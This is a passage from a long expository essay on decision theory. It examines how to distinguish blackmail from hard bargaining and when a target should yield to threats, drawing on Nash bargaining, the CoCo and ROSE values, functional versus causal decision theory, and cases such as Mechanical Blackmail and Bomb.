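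This repair separates the Baron's hard bargain from his blackmail. If the Countess defects, his best reply is to defect too, which gets him 1 instead of 0. The hard bargainer who says he will do so is therefore only warning her, and his commitment is a promise to cooperate half the time when she cooperates. The blackmailer is making a threat, because he would lose 101 by using the bomb instead of defecting. The hard bargain now counts as trade, although the Countess would still gain by being known to hold out for more. An agent that refused only blackmail in this sense would therefore have no protection against hard bargains.

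The repair's effect on the MacGuffin case is less clear. If the owner rejects £59 and keeps the MacGuffin, he is no worse off than if he had never met the collector, so by that comparison his refusal isn't a threat. But if he would have sold it for £20 had he never thought of holding out, refusing leaves him £10 worse off than that sale would have. "Never having made the threat" can mean either situation, so to apply the repair we have to choose a default for the threatener.

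The results for the other counterexamples depend on what people would do anyway. The definition's defender pointed out that if the flatmate knew her ultimatum would fail, she might move out, evict the other flatmate, or decide that she preferred a messy, fair household to a clean, unfair one. In any of those cases her strike is a warning, and he would gain nothing by committing to idleness. If she would rather clean alone than live in the mess, as her past behaviour suggests, it is a threat. A rescuer who would shoot a murderous kidnapper anyway is giving a warning, and so is the woman with the purse if she would rather fight than lose it. But if the purse holds only £5 and she would fight on principle, at the risk of serious injury, the repaired definition still counts her as an extortionist.

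The requirement also excludes some people whom almost everyone would call blackmailers. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that a threat can be blackmail even if carrying it out would benefit the blackmailer. If pressing the button earns Alice $500, for example, she would be ruining Bob for a small profit, and he might justly be furious. The repaired test is a sound guide to whether he should pay, but it doesn't capture what he is angry about.

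### Threateners who arrange to want the harm

If people refuse only threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out, threateners have a reason to make carrying them out hurt less. wedrifid was elsewhere more inclined to treat "blackmail" as a name for rejecting a division, but argued in one discussion that there is a real distinction, because the blackmailer does something worse for himself than his best alternative to an agreement in order to influence you. His critic replied that a blackmailer might be able to change his best alternative by altering his own preferences or creating other agents who want to do the harm.

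The parable that accompanies Armstrong's post includes a similar case. The Baron gives the letters to a trusted acolyte, who is to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. If the acolyte enjoys obeying orders, he loses nothing by publishing them. If the Countess looked only at his preferences, she would conclude that he was warning her.

Someone who agreed with the repair added a qualification that covers this. An act in the agent's own interest is still a threat if someone gave the agent that interest to change your behaviour and an earlier version of the agent would not have wanted to do it. Years before, a commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* had reached much the same rule, which was that the Countess should never pay people who would leave her alone if she were sure to refuse. She should pay people who would blackmail her regardless, unless somebody deliberately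 made them that way.

This protects her from the acolyte, but she now has to know why the threatener has his preferences. Deliberate design also may not be what matters. In the discussion of Nesov's post, someone compared blackmailers to poison arrow frogs. The frog's poison presumably takes resources to produce, does the frog no direct good, and exists only to make things worse for animals that eat it. Nobody designed the frog to influence predators, so by the commenter's rule a predator should treat the poison as a fact of nature and give in. Yet the poison evolved because predators respond to it, and it would have given frogs little advantage if predators had always eaten them anyway. The photographers who remain near lovers' meeting places after the others have gone bankrupt are similar.

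The incentive account classifies a threat by whether the readiness to do harm exists because targets give in to it, even if nobody planned it. A frog's poison, for example, can evolve because predators avoid poisonous frogs, but a single predator that eats one can't undo that evolution and will only be poisoned. Similarly, a target can have good reason to wish that everyone like her had always refused and still do best to yield now, unless somebody can infer from her choice how the others will choose.

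### Appealing to rights

The participant who came up with the purse example also suggested a way to deal with it, by comparing the purse's owner to a child who throws a tantrum in a shop unless his parent buys him a toy. The child meets the definition of an extortionist, because a parent known never to buy toys under pressure would face no tantrums. The participant was willing to call the child an extortionist, but not the woman with the purse. The child threatens trouble to get something he has no right to, while she threatens it to keep something that is hers.

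This matches how people speak, and it clears the rescuer of blackmail, since the kidnapper has no right to the hostage's life. It may clear the flatmate too, if her share of the housework is only half. But it judges the threat by first assuming what belongs to whom, which is the moral baseline again, with the same problems. The Soviet Union and the United States could each say that it was only defending its rights over Cuba.

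One can also leave rights out and accept the test's result in the purse case. The thief would do better if the owner expected nothing to deter him, and that is useful for him to know, even if nobody else would call him a victim of blackmail. On this view, the test identifies demands that a particular agent has reason to be known for refusing, whether or not the person making them is doing wrong. The purse owner can apply it too. If the thief says "hand it over or I'll hurt you", and hurting her would bring him nothing but trouble, she gains by being known to refuse him, just as he gains by being known to ignore her resistance. Each wants the other to give up trying to influence them, and the test doesn't determine which of them will succeed.

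## The view that blackmail is an unfair division of gains

Soon after Oscar Cunningham proposed a version of the refusal test in the comments on Armstrong's post, he decided that the letters and the MacGuffin were the same problem. In both, two people have to divide a gain that they can get only by agreeing. On this view, a blackmailer is someone who demands more than a fair share, so a decision theory that could recognise fair shares would not need a separate category for blackmail.

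He asked what happens if each party puts its gain from an agreement on a table. With the figures used earlier, the owner hands over the MacGuffin, which is worth £10 to him and £110 to the collector. She pays him £10 and puts £100 on the table. Both are as well off as if there had been no sale, and they have £100 to divide.

Publishing the letters would cost their holder £10 and the target £90. Suppose the holder instead destroys them and puts £10 into a pot, and the target adds £90. Before they divide the £100, each is as badly off as if the letters had been published. The holder's demand for £40 is equivalent to a demand for half the pot, which would return the holder's own £10 and add £40 from the target.

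Cunningham thought this seemed more like blackmail because there is an obvious way to divide the second £100. Each party takes back what it put down, as happens if the holder destroys the letters and asks for nothing. A target who always insists on her fair share will insist on her £90 and so refuse to pay.

But the general rule can't be that each party takes back what they put down. The collector put down all the money on the first table, so under that rule she would take all of it and the owner would sell at cost. Most people would think a fair price was higher, perhaps £60. Both tables hold the same amount, and the parties get the same if they fail to agree, yet the fair division seems to be 10 and 90 in one case and perhaps 50 and 50 in the other. Something besides these payoffs must explain the difference.

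SilasBarta suggested that people call a demand blackmail when they sense that giving in would shift the obvious division of gains against them next time, and that they seldom sense this about a trade. This may be true of people who expect to meet again, but it doesn't distinguish blackmail from trade in a single encounter between strangers.

A standard of fairness has one clear advantage over the refusal test in that it restrains both sides. Yudkowsky discussed Armstrong's seller who wants 99.9 per cent of everything a civilisation is worth. If half would be a fair price, the buyers could commit to paying no more than a tenth, and a seller who followed causal decision theory would accept. Yudkowsky thought a rational seller should refuse, and that each side should reject anything noticeably worse for it than the fair half. Under the refusal test, the buyers would hold out for as much as they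 could get.

Armstrong replied that he knew of no theory for determining where the division of gains begins. Before two agents bargain, each may or may not have built objects that help or harm the other. If one of them has built a bomb, it isn't obvious whether leaving it unexploded is a gain for them to share.

### How a threat changes the fair split

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys Bob's money. Baumann noted that this kind of extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both parties prefer a payment to the worst case.

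Suppose they can pay each other, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to each of them. The standard theories of bargaining then agree on a simple rule. Start from the disagreement point, which is what each gets if there is no deal, and divide any gain from a deal equally. The most they can have between them is $20,000, so if the disagreement point gives Alice *a* and Bob *b*, Alice ends up with

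*a* + ½(20,000 − *a* − *b*) = 10,000 + ½(*a* − *b*).

If they leave each other alone when they fail to agree, *a* and *b* are both 10,000. There is nothing to gain from a deal, and each keeps $10,000.

In John Nash's 1953 theory, each party instead begins by committing to a threat, which it will carry out if there is no deal. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, *a* and *b*. The formula shows that Alice should choose the threat that makes *a* minus *b* as large as possible. If she threatens to press the button, *a* is $9,500 and *b* is $0. A deal then gains them $10,500, which they split equally, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

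The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, proposed by Adam and Ehud Kalai, gives the same figures by a different calculation. It gives each player half of the largest total they could achieve together, which here is $10,000. It then adds or subtracts half the result of an imaginary contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Alice wins that contest by pressing the button, which puts her $9,500 ahead, so $4,750 is added to her share and subtracted from Bob's.

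No one presses the button in either theory. It only affects the terms of the deal, and it is worth half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to Alice. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor, describes a threat that costs nothing to carry out and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the CoCo value, the player who makes the threat gains $500 from it. Diffractor objects that anyone who divides gains this way gives everyone else a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt them.

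The same reason applies to victims. Baumann also considers giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If both buttons are part of the threat, the disagreement point is $7,500 for Alice and −$1,000 for Bob, which puts Alice ahead by $8,500 instead of $9,500. Alice then gets $14,250 and Bob gets $5,750, which is $500 more than he would get without his button.

If Nash's theory determined what was fair, Cunningham's approach would hardly ever identify blackmail. In Baumann's example, Alice asks for $1,000, which is less than the $4,750 of Bob's money that her fair share would include. The holder of the letters would be entitled to half the difference between 90 and 10, which is the £40 he demanded. Anyone who wants fairness to rule out these demands has to keep the threats out of the disagreement point.

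These theories don't automatically favour whoever has a bomb. The Baron's device would reduce his and the Countess's payoffs by 100 each, so threatening to use it gives him no advantage over her. If they could transfer payoffs to each other, they would divide their best total of 6 equally, with or without the device. The Baron got 5 in Armstrong's version because he alone could commit to a policy, whereas Nash and the Kalais let both players commit.

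### Taking the reward out of threats

Diffractor traced the CoCo value's reward for threats to the apparently harmless assumption that a player should never do worse by having more options. If Alice's button is stuck and will go off unless Bob pays for a repair, he will gladly pay, just as the owner of the faulty car pays the mechanic. If Alice then gains the option of leaving the button alone, the principle implies that she can't lose by it, so Bob must keep paying her as much as before, even though he was willing to pay only because nobody could have chosen otherwise.

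The principle also fails in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she gets a steering wheel, her opponent can then demand that she swerve some of the time.

Diffractor first suggested changing the outcome assumed when the players fail to agree. The players should fall back on an equilibrium, in which each does what is best for itself given what the other does, and divide any further gain equally. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so she would not press it if negotiations broke down. The fallback is then $10,000 each, and Alice gains nothing by threatening to press the button.

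This is much like treating warnings differently from threats, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose pressing the button earns Alice $500 instead. Pressing it is now her best move, so the fallback is $10,500 for her and nothing for Bob. A deal would gain them $9,500 in total, and half of that brings Alice to $15,250. She gets a larger share than Nash's theory gave her when pressing was costly, only because she would now slightly prefer to ruin him. A commenter on Diffractor's post pointed out that players would have an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, but didn't think this a very strong objection, since the other methods also reward dishonesty about preferences.

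The same commenter doubted that a threat should be discounted because the threatener wouldn't want to carry it out. An updateless agent can choose any policy, including driving straight ahead in Chicken whatever happens. Games also often have more than one equilibrium to fall back on. In Chicken, the first driver swerves in one equilibrium and the second driver swerves in another, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

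Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction). A coin toss decides which player has the initiative. That player chooses a move, then gives the other just enough to make the response that is best for both of them together as good for the other player as a selfish response. The other player can then suggest a better joint plan, and must leave the player with the initiative as much as before but keeps the rest. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over the two results of the toss.

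If Alice has the initiative and doesn't press the button, the total is $20,000 and Bob can get $10,000 by himself, so she can claim $10,000. If she presses it, Bob can get nothing by himself, but the total is only $9,500, so she can claim at most $9,500. Pressing reduces what she has to leave Bob by $10,000, but it reduces the total by $10,500. If Bob has the initiative, he leaves Alice the $10,000 she could have by not pressing, so each keeps $10,000 in either case.

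The next table compares the methods, with Alice's final amount first.

| Method | Pressing costs Alice $500 | Pressing earns Alice $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats set the disagreement point | $14,750, $5,250 | $15,250, $4,750 |
| Selfish play sets the disagreement point | $10,000, $10,000 | $15,250, $4,750 |
| ROSE value | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,500, $9,500 |

Under the ROSE value, shown in the right-hand column, Bob pays Alice only the $500 she gives up by sparing him, which seems much more sensible than $5,250.

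The proposal is less attractive for ordinary sellers. A critic described a baker who has already baked a loaf he has no use for, and who can only give it to a customer or throw it away. The customer then needs to pay him only a cent. The critic asked how an honest baker was supposed to make a profit. Similarly, if the MacGuffin's owner can only keep it or hand it over, the collector gets it for £10, which is what it is worth to the owner. Refusing to sell it for £11 would hurt the collector and do the owner no good, so the method gives him no more reward for it than it gives Alice for her button.

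Sellers can recover their profit if the rules let them name a price and make the sale depend on it. If both parties must agree to the terms, the ROSE price is halfway between their valuations, which is £60 for the MacGuffin. But rules that allow conditional moves like this can let threateners profit too.

The Baron's policy of defecting if the Countess cooperates and using the bomb otherwise is a move of this kind. Suppose he can choose it, she has only her three simple moves, and they can pay each other. If he has the initiative, he adopts the policy and claims 5 of the best total of 6, leaving her 1. If she has the initiative, she defects. He could then get 1 by responding selfishly, and the total would be 5 if he cooperated, so she claims 4 of the 6 and leaves him 2. Averaged over the two cases, he gets 3.5 and she gets 2.5, whereas each would average 3 if he had only simple moves. A bigger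 bomb wouldn't get him more. This is what Diffractor meant by saying that such threats still benefit whoever makes them, but no longer in proportion to the harm they threaten.

The method therefore removes the reward for a simple power to destroy, but only limits the reward for a conditional threat. It also has technical gaps. Where players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, so they must still bargain over which one to use, and Diffractor had not proved that one always exists.

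### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Other proposals assume a fair outcome and address what to do when someone demands more. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky used a prisoner's dilemma played four times. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating throughout therefore gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. One player might insist on defecting once while the other always cooperates, which would give the first player 14 and the second 9. The second player would still get more by accepting than if both defected throughout, but would then get the same offer from everyone who could predict that they would accept.

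Yudkowsky's rule was to accept less than a fair outcome only if the other party also does worse than it would have under the fair one. A player who thinks 12 each is fair should reject 11 for herself and 13 for her opponent, but can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him. She gets 2 less than she would under the fair outcome, but he gets 1 less, so he has no reason to exaggerate what he thinks is fair. Yudkowsky added that the calculation has to include the other party's alternatives. For example, buying half as much from an overpriced seller is no deterrent if the seller can sell the other half to someone else.

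In a later work of online fiction, Yudkowsky used chance to create these intermediate outcomes. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game over $10 offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you think $5 each is fair, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so would have done better to offer you half. You still get your $4 most of the time. In the story, children learn to do this with sweets, and they understand that a rejection isn't a punishment and may only mean that two people honestly disagreed.

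In 2024, another writer applied the same method to threats. Let *F* be what the person making the demand would get from a fair outcome, *U* what they get if you yield, and *R* what they get if you refuse. Making the demand doesn't pay as long as you yield with a probability *p* for which

*pU* + (1 − *p*)*R* < *F*, or *p* < (*F* − *R*)/(*U* − *R*).

Suppose 3 each is fair for the Baron and the Countess. The hard bargain gives him 4 if she accepts and 1 if she defects, so she should accept with a probability below 2/3 to keep his expected payoff below 3. The blackmail gives him 5 if she yields and −100 if she doesn't, so she can yield with any probability below 103/105, or about 0.981. If she yields with probability 0.98, he expects 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, which is less than the 3 he would get by being fair. She expects −2, because she gets 0 when she yields and loses 100 with probability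 0.02.

The table also applies the rule to the other examples. It shows what the target can expect to get at the limit, where the demand is only just not worth making, and what she would get by always yielding or always refusing once someone has made the demand.

| Demand | Fair outcome for the party making it | Yield with probability below | Target expects at the limit | Always yields | Always refuses |
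|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 of $10 | $5 | 5/6 | $3.33 | $4 | 0 |
| Baron's hard bargain | 3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Baron's blackmail | 3 | 103/105 | −1.90 | 0 | −100 |
| £40 for the letters | 0 | 1/5 | −£80 | −£40 | −£90 |
| Alice's $1,000 | $10,000 | 1/3 | $3,000 | $9,000 | 0 |

The Countess yields to the bomb far more often than she accepts the coin, because the Baron loses so much if she refuses after he has threatened to use the bomb that she needs to refuse only rarely to make the threat unprofitable. A bigger bomb wouldn't help him. If each of them lost a million instead of 100, she would yield even more often, and her expected loss would still be no more than 2.

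The rule is much harsher on Bob. Carrying out her threat costs Alice only $500, so he has to refuse her more than two times in three, and he loses everything each time. If pressing the button cost her nothing, yielding even occasionally would make her threat profitable. If pressing it earned her $500, she wouldn't fall below the $10,000 he thinks is fair even if he always refused. He would then have to accept that her button gives her a claim to something, or find another way to deter her. The method works best when carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the threatener, and it adds little to plain refusal when the threatener has hardly anything to lose.

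These losses occur only if someone makes the demand anyway. A Baron who could predict the Countess's odds would do better to propose 3 each. A Baron who can't predict them, or whose behaviour is fixed, may still make the threat. She then does worse than if she had yielded, though far better than if she always refused.

The target also has to know the payoffs of the person holding the letters. Suppose he convinces her that publishing them would cost him £90, when it would really cost him £10. She will then think it safe to yield with a probability of up to 9/13. If she yields with that probability, he makes about £25 on average from a threat that she thought would gain him nothing. The advice for a target who knows nothing about the other party's payoffs is to refuse outright, the policy that the random method was supposed to improve on.

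### When the parties disagree about what is fair

If two people who use this method have slightly different ideas of fairness, they lose only a little. If a proposer believes a 6 to 4 division is fair and the other person believes in equal shares, the proposer will end up with nothing about one time in six. The loss grows quickly as their ideas of fairness move apart. Suppose the Baron thinks the hard bargain, with 4 for him and 1.5 for the Countess, is fair. When he proposes it, she accepts less than two thirds of the time. When she proposes 3 each, he accepts less than a quarter of the time, because he has to keep her expected payoff below 1.5. Both defect after a rejection.

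In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for them. If you think that 12 each is fair and your opponent thinks that 11 for you and 13 for him is fair, you get 11 and he gets 12, which is better for both of you than the 10 and 11 in Yudkowsky's example. Neither of you can gain by exaggerating your own claim, because each player's opinion affects only what the other gets.

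The weakness of Armstrong's arrangement is that you also lose nothing by being mean. One commenter imagined "pirates", who look after themselves first but choose the outcome that is worse for the other player when two outcomes are equally good for them. Pirates would claim to believe that your fair share was tiny. Yudkowsky's rule deters them, since a player who allows you less also gets less. The commenter recognised that this deterrent was itself "pure blackmail", but approved of it because the pirate loses nothing by complying. Armstrong agreed that his own version left room for blackmail, since a player could threaten to adopt a harsher idea of fairness.

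*Cooperative Oracles* treats these ideas more formally. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited, and the players don't have to agree on the set in advance. But neither this approach nor the rules above explain where a player's idea of fairness should come from. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and asked readers to assume a "magical" solution to the problem of fair division, hoping that knowing how to use one might help someone find it.

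Payoffs alone can't show whether two agents gain equally. Doubling an agent's payoffs leaves its preferences unchanged, just as adding a fixed amount did with the letters, so a gain of 12 for one agent needn't equal a gain of 12 for another. If two people dividing apples disagreed about who was hungrier or needed more food, a payoff table wouldn't settle it. Money makes gains easier to compare, which is why an equal division could be calculated for Alice and Bob. Nash's theory of bargaining avoids comparing the agents' units, but it still has to measure each agent's gains from a disagreement point.

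An agent that learns what is fair from the agents it meets is easier to exploit. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone described a population that agrees on one fair division but has a few members who will accept less. If the others lost nothing by failing to agree with each other, each would have a reason to adopt a greedier standard to exploit those few. But when two greedy agents met, they would waste most of what they had to divide. The penalties for greed therefore have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from occasionally meeting an agent who accepts less.

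### Whether "fair" is another name for the default

In the letters case, the division that Cunningham identified as fair is just the default. He gave the target £90 of the £100 because she has £90 if the holder keeps quiet, and there is no other reason to split the £100 that way. With Alice and Bob, too, moving the disagreement point from pressing the button to not pressing it changes Alice's fair share by $4,750, even though the method of division stays the same.

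Armstrong made this point to Richard Kennaway in the comments on his post. A government might tell a shopkeeper that her taxes buy protection from criminals, or that they stop the police from wrecking her shop. The results of paying and not paying could be the same in both cases. Armstrong thought the difference lay in the disagreement point. Someone objected that paying has different effects, since it buys protection from criminals in one case and only stops the police from doing harm in the other. That is true of real police forces, but one could choose numbers that make the shop equally safe either way.

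Kennaway held that people know where they stood before a negotiation. Armstrong countered with the example of a buyer and a seller who have agreed on a car for £100, both presuming that it will be black, until the seller asks for more money. The question was whether the starting point was a black car or just a car. Kennaway answered that the seller was breaking their contract, and that the example wasn't difficult. Armstrong thought that much of the law, including contracts and ownership, exists to specify disagreement points. He took people's trouble agreeing about intellectual property as a sign that these points weren't natural facts that the law had discovered.

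However, fairness adds something to a default. If the default for the MacGuffin is no sale, every price between £10 and £110 leaves both parties better off, so we need a standard of fairness to explain what is wrong with a price of £109. Fairness also comes in degrees, so an agent can respond to a slightly greedy demand with a slightly lower chance of accepting it, without deciding whether the demand counts as blackmail.

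The two ideas coincide when there is nothing to gain over the default. If the holder keeps quiet without being paid, he and the target already have the best total available to them, and so do Alice and Bob if she leaves the button alone. Any payment then harms one party by exactly as much as it benefits the other, so no rule for dividing gains can justify it. Cunningham's view can therefore distinguish the clearest cases of blackmail, where someone demands a share when there is no gain to divide, from hard bargains, where someone demands too much of a real gain. But we can only make this distinction if we already know the default.

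The ultimatum game shows the same dependence from the target's side. A LessWrong user asked why it isn't a threat to announce that you will reject any offer below $5. Rejecting $4 costs you $4, so you would rather not do it, and you announce it only to change what the other player does. One answer was that insisting on $5 isn't a threat because $5 is your fair share, whereas insisting on $9 would be. If that is right, an agent must know what a fair share is before it can both refuse all threats and insist on fair shares. Otherwise, a proposer who wanted to keep $9 could call your refusal blackmail and refuse to give in to it.

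## When giving in to a threat makes the target worse off

Classifying a demand as blackmail isn't enough to work out what the target would lose by refusing. The car owner in the earlier example did well to refuse because the bomber visited far fewer refusers than payers. The same comparison works for any threat if it also accounts for the size of the demand and the chance that the threatener won't follow through.

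Let *d* be the demand, *h* the threatened harm, and *e* the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. Let *Y* be the chance that someone known to yield receives the threat, and *R* the chance that someone known to refuse receives it. If yielding ends the matter, a policy of yielding costs *Yd* on average and a policy of refusing costs *Reh*. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

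*Reh* < *Yd*, or equivalently *R*/*Y* < *d*/(*eh*).

The ratio on the right is the demand divided by the expected harm from refusing. It is less than one for any threat worth yielding to, so refusing leaves the target better off only if it makes threats rarer. How much rarer depends on the size of the demand. A commenter on a 2018 blog post by the philosopher Schwarz, *On Functional Decision Theory*, contrasted demands of $99,000 and $1, each backed by a threat of $100,000 in harm. If the harm is certain to follow a refusal, the target should refuse to pay $99,000 if refusers get less than 99 per cent as many threats as payers. She should refuse to pay $1 only if refusers get less than one threat for every 100,000 that payers get.

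### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case of this kind called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, when started, sends the target a letter explaining the threat and publishes the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once it is running, she can't stop it. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

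The program leaves no room for bluffing, so *e* is 1. Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *q*, whether the target is a payer or a refuser. A payer then gets the letter with probability *q* and a refuser with probability 1 − *q*. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 < *q* × $1,000,

which requires *q* to be more than 1000/1001, or about 99.9 per cent. If the blackmailer misjudges one person in 500, it is better to be a payer.

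Yudkowsky and Soares work through a slightly different version, in which payers always get the letter and 0.09 per cent of refusers get it by mistake. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a functional decision theorist refuses, even with the letter in her hand and even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At a higher error rate she pays. The paper gives 0.011 per cent as an example of such a rate, but this looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent. At 0.011 per cent, refusing would cost only $110 on average, while at 0.11 per cent it would cost $1,100. (Dollars stand for utility here, so the figure of $1,000,000 already includes any special dread of ruin.)

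Functional decision theorists therefore don't refuse all blackmail, but the most they will pay falls as the blackmailer's predictions become more accurate. If she predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, they will pay up to about $10,100 to avoid losing $1,000,000. If she is right 99.95 per cent of the time, they will pay only up to about $500.

### When the threat pays and refusing doesn't

Refusing a threat is not always safe, even when the threatener is sensible and would lose something by carrying it out. For example, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and she might do so if Bob refuses her demand.

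Suppose Alice demands $1,000, is certain to press the button if Bob refuses, and predicts with accuracy *q*. Bob should refuse if (1 − *q*) × $10,000 is less than *q* × $1,000, which is true when *q* is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Mechanical Blackmail requires higher accuracy because the demand there is a thousandth of what the target stands to lose, while Alice demands a tenth.

Alice can profit with much less accurate predictions. Her threats are profitable as long as more than 1/3 of her targets pay, the threshold in the earlier table. Suppose half the people she might threaten would pay, and she predicts correctly for 80 per cent of both payers and refusers. If she threatens only those she expects to pay, four out of five give her $1,000 and the fifth costs her $500, for an average gain of $700 per threat. Bob loses $800 on average if he is a payer and $2,000 if he is a refuser,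 so he is still better off paying.

This can happen because pressing the button hurts Bob twenty times as much as it hurts Alice. If half the potential targets are payers, and carrying out the threat costs the threatener *c*, threatening the predicted payers is profitable when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > *c*/*d*,

while refusing is the better policy when *q*/(1 − *q*) > *h*/*d*. If *c* is much smaller than *h*, there is a wide range of accuracy in which the threatener makes money and the target should pay. Baumann points to the same imbalance in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where he argues that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener.

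In Mechanical Blackmail, *c* and *h* are both $1,000,000, so the gap disappears if half the potential targets are payers, but it reappears if payers are more common. Suppose nine people in ten would pay and the blackmailer is right about 99.5 per cent of each group. For each potential target, she collects an average of about $896 from payers and loses $500 on refusers she misjudges. A refuser loses $5,000 on average and a payer only $995. Other people's willingness to pay can therefore keep blackmail profitable even when a target would do better to pay than to refuse.

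A counterthreat changes these figures. According to Baumann, if Bob is certain to retaliate with a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, it is as if Alice's button cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. She then profits only if her targets yield with a probability above 5/7. But a refusal that fails to deter her also costs Bob more, so the accuracy at which he should start refusing rises from 10/11 to 11/12.

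### When to pay

If the threatener doesn't respond to the target's policy, like the landslide in Nesov's example, *R* and *Y* are equal. The target should then give in whenever the loss from doing so is smaller than the expected harm.

Even a few blackmailers who threaten everybody can make paying worthwhile. Suppose most blackmailers predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay, but a fraction *u* threaten everybody. If they all carry out their threats, refusing is better only when *u* is less than *d*/*h*, where *d* is the amount demanded and *h* is the harm threatened. With a demand of $1 and a threatened harm of $100,000, paying is better even if only one blackmailer in 50,000 threatens everybody.

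Prediction that is poor or ignores the target's own policy has a similar effect. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagined a predictor who knows only that the Scots tend to choose one way in Newcomb's problem and the English the other. A blackmailer who worked like this would seldom threaten Scots if few of them paid. Refusers as a group would get fewer threats than payers, but only because more of them are Scottish. A Scot who became a payer would be no more likely to get a threat than before, so her own *R* and *Y* are equal, and she should pay if a demand arrives.

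MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between a regularity of this kind and a real prediction, so a tiny change in the predictor could reverse the advice. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, which would make it hard to say when a blackmailer's forecast depends on the target's decision procedure.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) proposes a way to avoid both problems. The agent looks for something in the world that she has practical evidence tracks her decision, such as a simulation of her, and weights what she could gain from it by the probability that it does track her decision. If she finds nothing like this, she acts as a causal decision theorist would. The advice can then change suddenly, but only where influencing the prediction becomes worthwhile. On this approach, someone facing a blackmailer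 who is merely a good judge of people should often pay a small demand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect prediction to matter more for computer programs, whose behaviour is often easier to predict than people's.

Paying may also be right when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. If pressing the button cost Alice only $1, she would profit from threatening people at random as long as more than one in 1,001 of them yielded. She would have little reason to find out who would refuse, and *R* would be nearly as high as *Y*.

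None of this includes the further threats that paying may attract. A causal decision theorist can count them, and will refuse if the demand plus the later losses exceeds the expected harm. In Mechanical Blackmail, though, one payment would have to lead to more than 999 further demands of $1,000 before a causal decision theorist would refuse. The dispute is over cases where reputation isn't enough to justify refusing.

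### Judging the act or the policy

Schwarz describes a case in which a reputation for giving in wouldn't matter. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but can make mistakes, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. Functional decision theorists point out that people who don't pay are unlikely to be in this position, but he thinks this is irrelevant because you are already in it and can no longer avoid it.

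The commenter with the $99,000 example objected that a functional decision theorist might well pay $1 to a fallible blackmailer. Schwarz accepted this, but replied that the theory would still recommend refusing some fallible blackmailers if they were reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, Schwarz's objection applies to blackmailers who threaten fewer than one refuser in 100,000.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone who has received the letter in Mechanical Blackmail knows she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so by this principle she should pay.

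His main example is called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would go right and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand box. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box and burns to death. Under the condition for refusing, going right is yielding to a demand for $100, and going left is the better policy unless death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶.

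*Pragmatic FDT* turns Bomb into a story about ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay $100 to get it back. The story adds only that a refusal leaves the extortionist worse off, which gives him a reason to avoid companies that refuse. The policy of refusing protects the company except once in a trillion trillion times, when it loses its data. The story makes refusing seem less bizarre, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question of why the company should still follow the policy on the one occasion when it knows that the policy has failed.

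The functional decision theorist's answer lies in how she uses the letter. She treats it as an input to her decision procedure, and asks what would follow from each output the procedure could give for that input:

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = *pay*)] = −$1,000 × *Y*

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = *refuse*)] = −$1,000,000 × *R*

When she receives the letter, she learns that she is choosing her response to a threat. But she doesn't treat the letter's arrival as fixed, because the blackmailer sent it after predicting that response. Schwarz finds it strange that she evaluates a refusal mainly by looking at cases in which nobody threatens her and she never refuses anything.

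Both sides agree about what to do before the blackmailer makes her prediction. At that point, a causal decision theorist would pay for a way to bind herself to refuse. With an error rate of 0.09 per cent, binding herself would be worth up to $100, since it would reduce her expected loss from $1,000 to $900. The two sides disagree about what she should do if she hasn't bound herself and the letter has arrived.

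They also measure success differently. Suppose 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers encounter the blackmailer with that error rate.
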